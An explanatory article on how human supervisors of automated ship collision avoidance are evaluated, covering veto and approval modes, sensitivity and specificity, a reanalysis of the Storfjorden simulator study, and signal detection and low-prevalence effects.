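# Human supervision of automated collision avoidance: correct non-intervention, active intervention and the cost of missed interventions

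## What does the supervisor of a collision avoidance system decide, and what counts as a mistake?

A collision avoidance system is software that detects a risk of collision, chooses a manoeuvre and can carry it out. Such systems work in cars, aircraft, drones and ships. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes one that pulled an F-16 out of a dive in 2016 after its student pilot had passed out. In that case, the software was a backup for the pilot. On ships the roles are usually reversed. The software steers, and a person on board or in a control room ashore watches it and may take control. That person is the supervisor, and taking control is called an intervention, or override.

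Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, expect automated collision avoidance at sea to need human supervision for the foreseeable future. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, states in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) that crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions and override it if required. The voluntary Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a binding version. The ship's master stays responsible throughout, even when working from an office ashore.

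The supervisor must override unsound manoeuvres and leave sound ones alone. A person can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. For example, someone who takes control at every alarm will never let an unsound manoeuvre through, but will also override sound ones, leaving little benefit from the automation.

### One crossing, step by step

Suppose a cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots under automatic control. A ferry approaches from its right, heading west at the same speed. Each is two nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so both will get there in ten minutes.

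The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, the COLREGs, give the two ships different duties. Rule 15, as published by the U.S. Coast Guard, requires the ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead. Here that is the cargo ship, the *give-way vessel*. Rule 17 requires the ferry, the *stand-on vessel*, to keep its course and speed. But the ferry may act once it becomes clear that the cargo ship is not taking the required action, and it must act when the cargo ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

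The cargo ship's system first has to detect the conflict. A navigator would notice that the ferry's compass bearing stays at 45 degrees while the distance shrinks, which is a sign of collision risk under Rule 7. Software usually uses the *closest point of approach*, the smallest distance between two ships along their predicted tracks. In this case it is zero.

The planner that Jose and colleagues used generates a set of candidate tracks, each with a different change of course or speed, and predicts how the encounter would go on each. It then adds up penalties for collision risk, for breaching the COLREGs, for departing from the autopilot's course and speed, and for changing the previous command. For a situation S, it picks the track τ with the lowest total penalty φ(S, τ), and it repeats the calculation every five seconds. The track it picks can still be wrong if someone set a penalty badly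 or the calculation leaves out a vessel.

Suppose the system now alerts the supervisor and draws its planned turn on the chart, 40 degrees to starboard, starting in 90 seconds. If we ignore the time the turn takes, the cargo ship will pass behind the ferry and come no closer than about 0.8 nautical miles.

The supervisor has those 90 seconds to check that the ferry is where the chart shows it and that the planned turn won't lead into another hazard. The turn must also be early enough, and large enough for the ferry's crew to notice, as Rules 8 and 16 require. If the plan passes these checks, the right decision is to leave it alone and keep watching, since Rule 8 also requires a check on the manoeuvre until the other ship is past and clear.

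In another version of this example, a small wooden fishing boat is drifting with its engine off, about a mile along the new course. It sits low in the water, and the radar has not detected it. Under Rule 6, navigators must allow for the possibility that radar may not detect small vessels at an adequate range. The turn still avoids the ferry as well as before, but it points the cargo ship at the fishing boat, which the ship will reach five minutes after the turn begins.

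A supervisor who spots the boat through a window or on a camera has to override the system. Slowing to 5 knots on the original course would be enough, because the ferry would then pass ahead at roughly 0.9 nautical miles and the boat would stay well off to the side. The missed detection makes the override necessary because the system, unaware of the boat, planned a turn that endangers it, whereas the original course did not. For simplicity, Jose and colleagues gave their simulated system perfect knowledge of other vessels' positions, which real radar does not guarantee, so their trials exclude this kind of fault.

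In this case, the ferry set off an alarm. If the boat had been lying on the original course with no ferry nearby, the system would have reported nothing, and only the supervisor's own lookout could have caught the problem.

### Approval, veto and what silence means

The system in the crossing above used *veto mode*, in which it acts when the countdown ends unless the supervisor stops it. In *approval mode*, it acts only if the supervisor agrees. Approval mode corresponds to level 5 and veto mode to level 6 on a scale of automation levels in an article hosted by SKYbrary, an aviation safety library.

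Ship designs include both approval mode and veto mode. The trials by Jose and colleagues used approval mode, in which the supervisor either accepts the proposed track or takes over the vessel. *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, from the ship certification company DNV, distinguishes "decision support" from "supervised autonomy". In decision support, an operator decides whether to act on the system's advice. In supervised autonomy, which is equivalent to veto mode, the system acts without waiting for acknowledgement and the operator can stop it.

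Suppose the supervisor is on the telephone and does not respond. In veto mode, silence counts as consent, so the ship turns and the ferry passes safely. In approval mode, silence counts as refusal, so the ship holds its course and collides with the ferry. If the fishing boat is also present, the ship turns towards it in veto mode, while in approval mode the ship stays clear of the boat but remains in conflict with the ferry. Silence can therefore be dangerous in either mode. Which mode better protects an inattentive supervisor depends on whether the system's plan or the ship's present course is more often dangerous, and for a give-way vessel in a real conflict, the present course is already dangerous.

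The mode also changes how a supervisor can fail. In approval mode, a supervisor lets a bad manoeuvre through by pressing "accept", while in veto mode they only have to do nothing. This makes it harder to judge supervisors from a log in veto mode, because a person who checked the plan and agreed with it leaves the same record as a person who was not looking. Both get credit for a correct decision whenever the manoeuvre is sound.

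### The four outcomes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task. The supervisor must search for, notice and then interpret cues that something is wrong. There are four possible results, depending on whether a fault is present and whether the supervisor acts.

| Does the situation need an override? | What the supervisor does | Outcome | In the crossing |
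|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Overrides in time | Correct intervention (true positive, TP) | Sees the fishing boat, takes control and slows down |
| Yes | Does not override in time | Missed intervention (false negative, FN) | Lets the ship turn towards the boat |
| No | Overrides | Unnecessary intervention (false positive, FP) | Takes control although the turn clears the ferry and there is no boat |
| No | Leaves the system alone | Correct non-intervention (true negative, TN) | Lets the ship turn behind the ferry |

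According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), people who rely too much on a system fail to detect its wrong outputs, while people who trust it too little, or trust themselves too much, override correct ones.

Two rates summarise a supervisor's record, one for each half of the job:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of situations needing an override in which the supervisor overrides in time. Specificity is the share of situations needing no override in which the supervisor does not intervene. Studies in ship simulators have scored navigators with these measures.

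An intervention is unnecessary if the system's manoeuvre was acceptable, even if a better one was available. If the system plans an acceptable turn, a supervisor who takes over to slow down instead has intervened unnecessarily, and so has one who takes over only to start the same turn a minute sooner. The scoring covers only the decision to take control, so an officer who rightly overrides the system and then handles the ship badly still gets a true positive.

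The COLREGs use terms such as "ample time" and "safe distance", which leave room for judgement about which situations needed an override. A tester can ask several experienced navigators to rate each situation independently and keep only those on which they agree. This gives each remaining situation an agreed answer, but it excludes borderline cases, which may be where supervisors have the most trouble.

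### Why "in time" belongs in the definition

An override that comes too late to help counts as a missed intervention, even if the supervisor saw the problem and did everything else right. Hobbs and colleagues explain why with the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still within the safety limits because it hasn't hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. They therefore call a state safe only if the controls can still keep the system within those limits from then on.

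A supervisor's deadline is the last moment at which the ship is still safe in that stronger sense. In the crossing, the ship starts its turn 90 seconds after the alarm and would reach the fishing boat six and a half minutes after the alarm. If it must begin to steer away at least two minutes before that, and taking control takes 30 seconds, the deadline is four minutes after the alarm. An override at three minutes is therefore a correct intervention, even though the veto countdown ran out long before, while an override at five minutes is too late and counts as a missed intervention.

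The deadline also depends on who takes over. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety in this sense can only be defined for a particular controller. A slow supervisor, or a remote one with a lagging connection, has an earlier deadline than an officer at the helm. The MASS Code calls for a design that gives the human "ample time and sufficient information" and an override that allows immediate control. Neither clause specifies a length of time, so a tester has to work out the deadline for each situation.

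### The system's errors and the supervisor's errors

Engineers use the same words to score the system itself. A detector produces a false negative, or miss, when it fails to detect a boat, and a false positive, or false alarm, when it reports a boat where there is only a wave. The supervisor's errors concern whether to take control. It is therefore best to use "missed detection" and "false alarm" for the system's errors, and "missed intervention" and "unnecessary intervention" for the supervisor's.

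The supervisor's errors don't match the system's errors one to one. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) discusses trains whose software may mistake an object for a person and brake unnecessarily, possibly causing no more than a delay. A supervisor who accepts that delay and lets the train brake has made no error, so the system's false positive counts as a true negative for the supervisor. The same is true when a ship mistakes a wave for an obstacle and turns slightly in open water. If the turn would put the ship on a rock, however, the supervisor needs to override it, and not doing so is a missed intervention. A missed detection can also be harmless, for example if the undetected boat is two miles astern.

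The system can also make both errors at once. The train study cites a fault detection task in which the software missed the real fault and highlighted a sound area instead. The combined effect was worse than the sum of the effects of a separate miss and false alarm. Other errors occur in planning rather than detection, as when the system detects the ferry correctly but turns to port, across the ferry's bow.

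The system's errors determine the *base rate*, the share of all supervised situations in which an override is needed. Improving the software lowers the base rate, but it does not automatically improve the supervisor's sensitivity or specificity, which are separate quantities.

### Why accuracy misleads

It is tempting to boil the record down to one number, the share of decisions that were right:

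Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Suppose 5% of situations need an override, or 50 in every 1,000. A supervisor who never intervenes misses all 50 but is right about the other 950, which gives an accuracy of 95%, the same as having no supervisor.

Compare a supervisor who catches 40 of the 50 and intervenes unnecessarily in 95 of the 950 sound cases. Sensitivity is 80% and specificity 90%, and accuracy comes out at 89.5%, *below* the empty chair. The reason shows when the formula is written another way:

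Accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

With a fault base rate of 5%, specificity gets nineteen times the weight of sensitivity. That weighting reflects only how rare faults are, not a judgment that an unnecessary intervention matters nineteen times as much as a missed one.

For the same reason, accuracy measured in one setting does not apply to another where overrides are needed more or less often. In a simulator test where half the situations need an override, the empty chair, which never intervenes, scores 50% and the active supervisor scores 85%. At sea, where faults are rarer, the empty chair would score higher than the same supervisor if only 5% of situations needed an override.

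## Are supervisors really better at leaving the system alone than at overriding it?

Researchers in Norway ran a simulator test in which half of the situations needed an override and half did not, so it measured both parts of the supervisor's job on the same people. Specificity (how often supervisors left the system alone when no override was needed) was equal to sensitivity (how often they overrode it when an override was needed), so the test did not show that supervisors are better at leaving the system alone.

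A later experiment, by a team with some of the same researchers, gives the idea more support because its participants tended to make passive decisions. Both experiments are inconclusive, but for different reasons.

### The Storfjorden test

The simulated ship was an 80-metre container feeder crossing the route of the local ferries in Storfjorden, north-western Norway. The researchers built eight scenarios from a record of 1,010 real ferry crossings. They picked difficult encounters, and in several of them the real ships had departed from the COLREGs. Seven people each completed all eight scenarios in random order, for a total of 56 runs.

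Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) appear to describe the same group in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, where the participants are senior-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. The results therefore come from people near the end of their training, who may not behave like officers with decades of experience.

The students imagined that they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships. They knew where the ships were but had not been following the traffic around them. When a ship raised a red flag, the student walked onto the simulated bridge, which had a radar, a 120-degree view of the fjord and two electronic charts. One chart showed the original route, with the system's proposed detour as a dotted red line. The system worked in veto mode, meaning that the autopilot would start to follow the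 detour after one to two minutes unless the student intervened.

The students did not know that there was no collision avoidance software and that an experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance. With prepared routes, every student faced the same plan in the same traffic, so the researchers could compare their decisions directly. In a test of ordinary ship handling, by contrast, two navigators who start from the same position can be in quite different situations a few minutes later.

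In the first scenario, a northbound ferry approached the container ship from starboard, so the container ship had to give way. A second ferry approached from port and had to give way to the container ship. A third vessel, heading west, posed no risk. The plan was to pass behind the northbound ferry, which complies with the COLREGs, and the correct decision was to leave the plan alone. In some other scenarios the plan was to hold course and speed, for example because the other ships had to keep clear.

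Three experts independently judged whether each scenario needed an override. The researchers then compared the students' decisions with the experts' judgments and sorted the 56 runs into the four outcomes.

### Equal rates, and what they imply

The students made as many correct interventions as correct non-interventions, and as many missed interventions as unnecessary ones. The runs must therefore have been split evenly, with 28 needing an override and 28 not needing one. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were equal.

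In a test with equal halves, the gap between the two rates has a simple form (leaving aside overrides that came too late):

Specificity − sensitivity = (28 − FP)/28 − TP/28 = 1 − (TP + FP)/28

TP + FP is the total number of overrides, so the gap between specificity and sensitivity depends only on how often the supervisors took control, not on whether they did so in the right runs. Specificity is higher if they override in fewer than 28 of the 56 runs, and sensitivity is higher if they override in more than 28. The students overrode in 28, exactly as often as the experts thought they should.

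The equal rates show that this group was not too passive overall, but they don't measure how well the students told good plans from bad ones. A student who tossed a coin in every run would also, on average, have equal sensitivity and specificity, at 50% each.

### Opposite habits among the students

The balanced totals combine candidates who behaved very differently. Candidate 1 overrode in seven of the eight scenarios, which caught all four unsound plans but also rejected three of the four sound ones. Candidate 4 overrode only twice. One override was in scenario 8, where every student took control and the experts agreed that they should. If the other was also correct, candidate 4's sensitivity was 50% and specificity 100%. If it was unnecessary, the figures were 25% and 75%. In both cases, specificity was 50 points higher than sensitivity.

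| | Overrides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Specificity minus sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 7 of 8 runs | 100% | 25% | −75 points |
| Candidate 4 | 2 of 8 runs | 25% or 50% | 75% or 100% | +50 points |
| All seven | 28 of 56 runs | Equal to specificity | Equal to sensitivity | 0 |

Candidate 4 fit the asymmetry, being good at leaving the system alone but poor at overriding it. Candidate 1 had the opposite problem. The other five students overrode the system just under four times each on average, and candidate 7, who had the highest accuracy, did well on both measures. Whether supervisors were better at one task than the other therefore varied from person to person, and a single answer for the whole group may hide this more useful finding.

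The students' opinions of the system do little to explain these habits. After the runs, they rated how well they had understood the reasoning behind its suggestions, from 0 to 100%. The researchers found no clear link between this rating and how often or how accurately a student intervened. If participants are numbered the same way in the questionnaire and the scoring, candidates 1 and 4 gave almost identical ratings for understanding (74% and 72%) and for the system's trustworthiness (66% and 70%). Candidate 1 was also more comfortable than candidate 4 relying on the system for critical decisions (68% against 45%), despite overriding it nearly every time.

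### How much depended on two scenarios

All seven students made the right decision in scenario 8, but only two did in scenario 5. The other five took control although the experts judged the plan to be sound.

Scenario 5 was confusing because one of the ferries gave way to a large cruise ship despite having the right of way, which had little to do with the system. A student who expected everyone to follow the COLREGs might reasonably have wanted to take control at that point. For two of the five, taking control made matters worse. They ended up too close to another vessel and, as the interviews afterwards revealed, had not noticed. They believed they had understood the situation and handled it adequately.

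Leaving out both of these scenarios would remove seven correct interventions from the runs that needed one, and five unnecessary interventions and two correct non-interventions from the runs that didn't. The remaining 42 runs would contain 16 overrides in total, when 21 were needed, and specificity would be 24 points higher than sensitivity. A slightly different choice of encounters could therefore have produced the asymmetry with the same seven people. This is not a better estimate, because there is no good reason to drop only these two scenarios.

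Five students overrode unnecessarily in scenario 5, and candidate 1 must have done so in at least two others. At least seven of the 28 sound runs therefore had unnecessary interventions, so specificity was at most 75%. Sensitivity equalled specificity, so it was also at most 75%. This means the students failed to stop at least a quarter of the unsound plans, even though an alarm had called them to the bridge each time and they had nothing else to do. They did well in simple traffic and worse in complicated traffic.

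Some of the unnecessary interventions may reflect impatience rather than wrong judgement. Several students said they took control because they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible, and they seem to have agreed with the plan itself. One student took control after just 15 seconds.

In approval mode, these students could have pressed "accept" and the ship would have turned at once. In this test, they could start the turn early only by overriding the system. Each such run counts as an unnecessary intervention. Counting it as a correct non-intervention instead would raise specificity by 3.6 points and leave sensitivity unchanged. Reclassifying three such runs would open a gap of 11 points in favour of leaving the system alone. The asymmetry may have failed to appear partly because impatient students overrode plans they liked rather than wait for the countdown.

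### Who decides that an override was needed?

All of these figures depend on the experts' answers. In software testing, a *test oracle* is the person or program that decides whether a result is right. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, explain why the oracle for ship manoeuvres is still usually a person. The COLREGs deliberately leave room for judgement so that they can cover a very wide range of encounters. Some researchers have tried to turn the rules into formal logic, which can express conditions about the order and timing of events. Another approach assigns penalties and scores for encounters with a single ship. Vasanthan and colleagues say that turning the rules' qualitative terms into explicit criteria remains difficult.

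The method behind the Storfjorden test deals with this by keeping only scenarios that several experts agree on, but it loses the borderline ones.

Decisions that Jose and colleagues collected from four experienced officers suggest what such a rule might remove. Each officer accepted or declined a proposed manoeuvre in four trials. All four accepted it in the first two. In the third, where two ships approached head-on, three declined and one accepted. In the fourth, one declined and three accepted. If these officers had been the expert panel, the rule would have removed half of the trials, including the one in which most of them found the manoeuvre unacceptable.

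The three officers declined because they wanted to talk to the other ships and then choose a different manoeuvre, one that breached a COLREG rule. Navigators sometimes agree on such arrangements by radio. So whether the system's plan needed an override depends on whether the experts judge it against the written rules or against what a crew could have negotiated.

The officers declined 4 of 16 plans, but this doesn't show whether they were better at leaving the system alone than at overriding it. Jose and colleagues had no expert answers to compare the decisions with, and they did not set out to measure performance. The officers could also pause and rewind the video. We would expect a high acceptance rate from passive supervisors, but also from good supervisors who had seen mostly good plans.

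Agreement among experts does not prove that they are right. If a scenario were so ambiguous that three experts each chose between two answers at random, they would still all agree a quarter of the time, and the scenario would enter the test with a label that looks certain. The test has only eight scenarios, and one wrong label affects seven runs. If one of the four "unsound" plans was really acceptable, every student who correctly left it alone was marked as having missed an intervention.

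The Storfjorden study may have counted some reasonable decisions not to intervene as missed interventions. Madsen and colleagues write that four of the eight proposals were sub-optimal. None of these four would have led to a collision, but better solutions existed and the students should preferably have chosen them. This sets a lower threshold for taking control than usual, since supervisors are normally expected to leave an acceptable manoeuvre alone even if a better one exists. A student who would have chosen a different manoeuvre, but let the ship carry on because the proposed one would work, would have counted as missing an intervention.

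The test therefore measured how often students corrected poor plans, and it is weaker evidence of how often they would stop a dangerous one. A route that leads straight at another ship is probably easier to recognise than a clumsy one, so students would probably be more sensitive to serious faults than their score indicates, but nobody tested this. A dangerous plan could also look normal on the chart, for example if the system had failed to detect a small boat. The Storfjorden scenarios did not include undetected vessels.

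A student can also score correctly while misunderstanding the situation. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard and the system's route was sub-optimal. From the chart, the students thought their ship would turn to port and pass ahead of both. The route actually passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. A student who took control to avoid crossing ahead of both ships would have made the right decision, but because of a danger that did not exist. The scoring can't distinguish this student from one who understood what was wrong with the route, and the student who misunderstood it might not do as well next time.

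### How much can 28 runs tell us?

Even with perfect labels, 28 runs are not many. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the test. For a share p of correct decisions in n runs, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

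The students made the right decision in at most 21 of the 28 runs that needed an override. If they got 21 right, the interval for sensitivity runs from 57% to 87%. If they got 14 right, it runs from 33% to 67%. The first range includes both supervisors who catch most unsound plans and supervisors who miss more than four in ten.

The gap between specificity and sensitivity is even less certain because it combines the error in both rates. If both are 75%, the interval for the gap runs from roughly −23 to +23 percentage points. The test is therefore compatible with no difference, with specificity 20 points higher, or with sensitivity 20 points higher.

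Those calculations treat the 28 runs as independent, but the runs came from seven people who each faced the same four unsound plans. Someone who is quick to take control in one run is likely to be quick in the next, so a second run with the same person adds less information than a run with a new person would. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per person and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same person. If we assume a moderate correlation of 0.3, the 28 runs are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the interval around 75% widens to between 49% and 90%.

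The scenarios need the same correction. All seven students overrode the system in scenario 8, which may be due more to the scenario than to the students. With seven runs per scenario and the same correlation of 0.3, the 28 runs provide only as much information as 10 independent runs.

The gap between specificity and sensitivity depends heavily on who takes part, because a student who is eager to override raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If a second person like candidate 4 had replaced candidate 1, the group would have overridden 23 times instead of 28, and specificity would have been 18 points higher than sensitivity. Changing one volunteer could therefore have made this test evidence for the asymmetry.

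The samples for individual students are even smaller. Candidate 1's specificity of 25% comes from one correct decision in four, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 70%. Certifying or rejecting a supervisor on that basis would be unwise.

Settling the question would require a much larger test. If true sensitivity were 65% and true specificity 80%, researchers would need about 135 independent runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At eight runs per person, that means at least 34 participants, and more once we allow for repeated runs by the same people. They would also need many more than eight scenarios.

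The Storfjorden totals therefore don't show the asymmetry, but the test was too small to rule it out. The conditions were also unusual, because the students had never worked with such a system and half of its plans were faulty, far too many for a real product. People who see a bad plan every few minutes may become more willing to intervene than people who see one every few months. However, two of the seven said afterwards that none of the suggestions had seemed misleading.

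### Passive decisions with a more informative display

The students in Storfjorden saw little more than a line on a chart. All seven wanted to fast-forward the situation to see how the manoeuvre would turn out. Four asked which COLREG rules the system was applying, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) developed displays of this kind and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. The displays add what they call transparency layers, each of which uses labels, diagrams or simulations to show a different aspect of what the system is doing and why.

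The researchers wanted to know whether the layers improved *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the relevant things, such as a ferry to starboard. At level 2, they understand what this means, for example that their own ship has to give way. At level 3, they can predict what will happen next, such as how far behind the ferry their ship will pass. The researchers measured this with the situation awareness global assessment technique, in which the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, hides the displays, asks questions about the current situation and compares the answers with the facts. This avoids relying on people's own sense of how well they understand, which had no clear connection with their accuracy in Storfjorden.

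Participants preferred the layers that support level 3, predicting what comes next, but the layers did not improve awareness equally at all three levels. Madsen and colleagues also observed a "tendency toward passive decision-making". They concluded that designers have to balance the amount of information against what a navigator can take in.

This is the closest that any of these ship studies comes to showing the asymmetry. If "passive" means that people took control less often, the formula for a balanced test applies, and specificity is higher than sensitivity once there are fewer overrides than needed. But a tendency in that direction doesn't establish a gap, because people who used to intervene too often could become more passive and end up with the two rates equal.

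A 2024 talk by the lead author, Madsen, gives a slightly more favourable picture. *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* listed "better performance with transparency layers" and improved level 3 awareness among its main points, along with "refrain from intervention when necessary". The last phrase could describe what navigators did well or what a good display should help them do, so it does not establish that they were better at refraining than at intervening.

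Performance improved while people became more passive. The table shows how both can happen together, using two invented results for 100 sound and 100 unsound plans. In both results, the layers reduce overrides and raise accuracy.

| Invented example | Overrides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without layers | 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30 |
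| With layers, first version | 75 | 65% | 90% | 77.5% | 35 |
| With layers, second version | 93 | 78% | 85% | 81.5% | 22 |

In the first version, the layers lead people to trust the system's plans in general, so they stop overriding most of the sound plans but also let more unsound ones through. In the second version, the layers help people see which plans are sound, and both kinds of error become rarer. A report of better performance and more passive decisions fits either version, although the first would be bad for anyone who relies on the supervisor to prevent collisions. We can only distinguish the two by counting all four outcomes, with and without the layers.

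Other research on transparency is more encouraging. According to the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* notice for Koen van de Merwe, a co-author of the 2025 experiment, his dissertation found that transparency makes it easier to decide whether to intervene. But supervisors could find the decision easier and still be more passive. The 2025 experiment suggests that they may lean towards leaving the system alone, at least when the display explains the system's plans well, but it does not establish that they are better at leaving it alone than at overriding it.

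## Is the gap a lack of skill or a reluctance to act?

Suppose a supervisor leaves 90% of sound plans alone but stops only 60% of unsound ones. They may be poor at recognising bad plans, or they may recognise many of them but want stronger proof before taking control. Training in traffic judgement could help with the first problem but would do little for the second. Researchers can use both rates to tell these problems apart with *signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

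### Evidence and threshold

After checking the chart, the radar and the view from the window, the supervisor has some level of suspicion about the planned turn. Unsound plans usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but heavy traffic can make a sound turn look alarming, and an unsound turn can look tidy on the chart. If we plot how often each level of suspicion occurs, we get two overlapping bell curves, one for sound plans and one for unsound plans.

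The supervisor overrides a plan when their suspicion of it passes a level called the decision threshold. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids every error. A high threshold lets some unsound plans through, and a low one stops some sound plans.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes airport screening in these terms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) do the same in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* for people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness. They point out that features of the task, the system and the person can affect how well someone detects errors and how readily they report them.

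Two numbers describe the supervisor:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½[z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

*Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. At zero, the supervisor can't tell sound plans from unsound ones at all. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. It is zero for a neutral supervisor, positive for one who needs strong evidence to override, and negative for one who overrides on weak evidence. (Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing, because it is not the share of unsound plans that the supervisor stops.)

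For the supervisor with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90:

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

c = −½[0.25 + (−1.28)] ≈ 0.51

Now keep d′ at 1.53 and move only the threshold:

| Threshold c | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.51 | 90% | 60% |
| 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.51 | 60% | 90% |
| 1.00 | 41% | 96% |

The people in all four rows are equally skilled, so reluctance to intervene can by itself produce high specificity with low sensitivity. The supervisor who overrides 10% of sound plans could stop 78% of unsound ones without learning anything new, but would then override 22% of sound ones.

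Skill still affects the size of the gap. With c at 0.51, a supervisor with a d′ of 0.5 has a specificity of 78% and a sensitivity of 40%. If d′ is 3, the figures are 98% and 84%. Better discrimination therefore shrinks the gap from 38 points to 14 at the same threshold.

"Reluctance" here describes behaviour, not motive. A supervisor who fears a reprimand and one who has learned that the system is usually right can have the same criterion, c.

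### What the Storfjorden students' thresholds were

The seven students in the Storfjorden simulator test had equal sensitivity and specificity, which makes the group's threshold exactly neutral. Both rates were at most 75%, so d′ was at most 1.35.

But individual thresholds varied widely. Candidate 1 stopped all four unsound plans, which is a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so the formulas need a correction. A common one adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of runs before calculating each rate. With this correction, Candidate 1 has a c of −0.90. Candidate 4, who overrode only twice, has a c of 0.64 if both overrides were correct and 0.52 if one was unnecessary, so the two students were on opposite sides of neutral in either case.

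Their skill is much harder to judge from eight runs each. Candidate 4's d′ is 1.28 if both overrides were correct, but zero if only one was.

Pooling such people also makes a group look less skilled than its members are. Suppose two supervisors both have a d′ of 1.53, but one has a threshold (c) of −1 and the other +1. Their pooled sensitivity and specificity are both about 68%, which suggests a neutral group with a d′ of only 0.96. A tester who wants to know whether supervisors lack skill or are reluctant to act should therefore calculate d′ and c for each person before averaging.

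### When the formulas mislead

The formulas assume that suspicion varies by the same amount for sound and unsound plans. It may well vary more for unsound plans, because they range from a slightly late turn to a course straight at another ship.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for sound plans and 1.5 for unsound ones, and the supervisor again has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose also that the test has equal numbers of sound and unsound plans, and that someone with the same perception overrides every plan that is more likely to be unsound than sound. That person would have a sensitivity of about 67% and a specificity of about 84%, so 17 points of the original 30-point gap would remain even without any reluctance.

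A tester can check whether the two spreads are equal by asking supervisors to rate their confidence in each decision. Each level of confidence works like a separate threshold, and if the spreads are equal, plotting z(sensitivity) against z(1 − specificity) gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

The formulas also assume that every fault produces some evidence and that all the evidence fits on one scale. This does not hold for the drifting fishing boat that the radar has not detected, because a supervisor who looks only at the chart has no more reason to suspect a plan that leaves out the boat than a sound one.

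Suppose the display does not reveal the fault in a third of unsound plans, and the supervisor overrides these plans only as often as sound ones, 10% of the time. An overall sensitivity of 60% then means that the supervisor stops 85% of the faults that the display does reveal, and c for these visible faults is only 0.12. The main problem is that some faults are invisible, even though the overall figures make the supervisor look reluctant to act. Moving to a neutral threshold would raise overall sensitivity only from 60% to 63%.

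Slow overrides can distort c too, because a late override has the same effect on the formulas as a decision to hold back.

### Rare faults raise the threshold

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an early laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

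Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the effect with collision hazards. Sixteen licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard that would require a response, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. After each answer they learned whether they were right. Every driver did one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did.

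| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Discriminability d′ | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| Threshold c | 0.24 | 0.99 |

When hazards were rare, the drivers missed more than twice the share they had missed before, but d′ did not change significantly. They could tell hazards from ordinary traffic about as well as before, but needed more evidence to report one. Two of the follow-up experiments found a slightly higher d′ when hazards were rare, which Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of unequal spreads.

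In a further experiment, 32 drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of the clips contained one and 56.9% when 1% did. Half of the drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events, which told them to look out for such events. The warning made no significant difference, so telling supervisors about the effect is unlikely to be enough.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether people also miss very dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. They combined the same data with ratings from 48 other drivers of how dangerous each clip looked. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but they still missed them at least twice as often when hazards were rare. Some of these misses may have been slips of the finger. For the most dangerous quarter of clips, the increase in misses fell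 from 12 percentage points to 6 when drivers could correct their answers.

The effect also depends on feedback. Without feedback after each clip, the drivers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones. This difference was not significant, but Song and Wolfe's more detailed analysis did find a small effect in this experiment. In other tasks without feedback, such as deciding whether ambiguous dots are blue or purple, people can instead accept a wider range of things as targets when real targets become rare.

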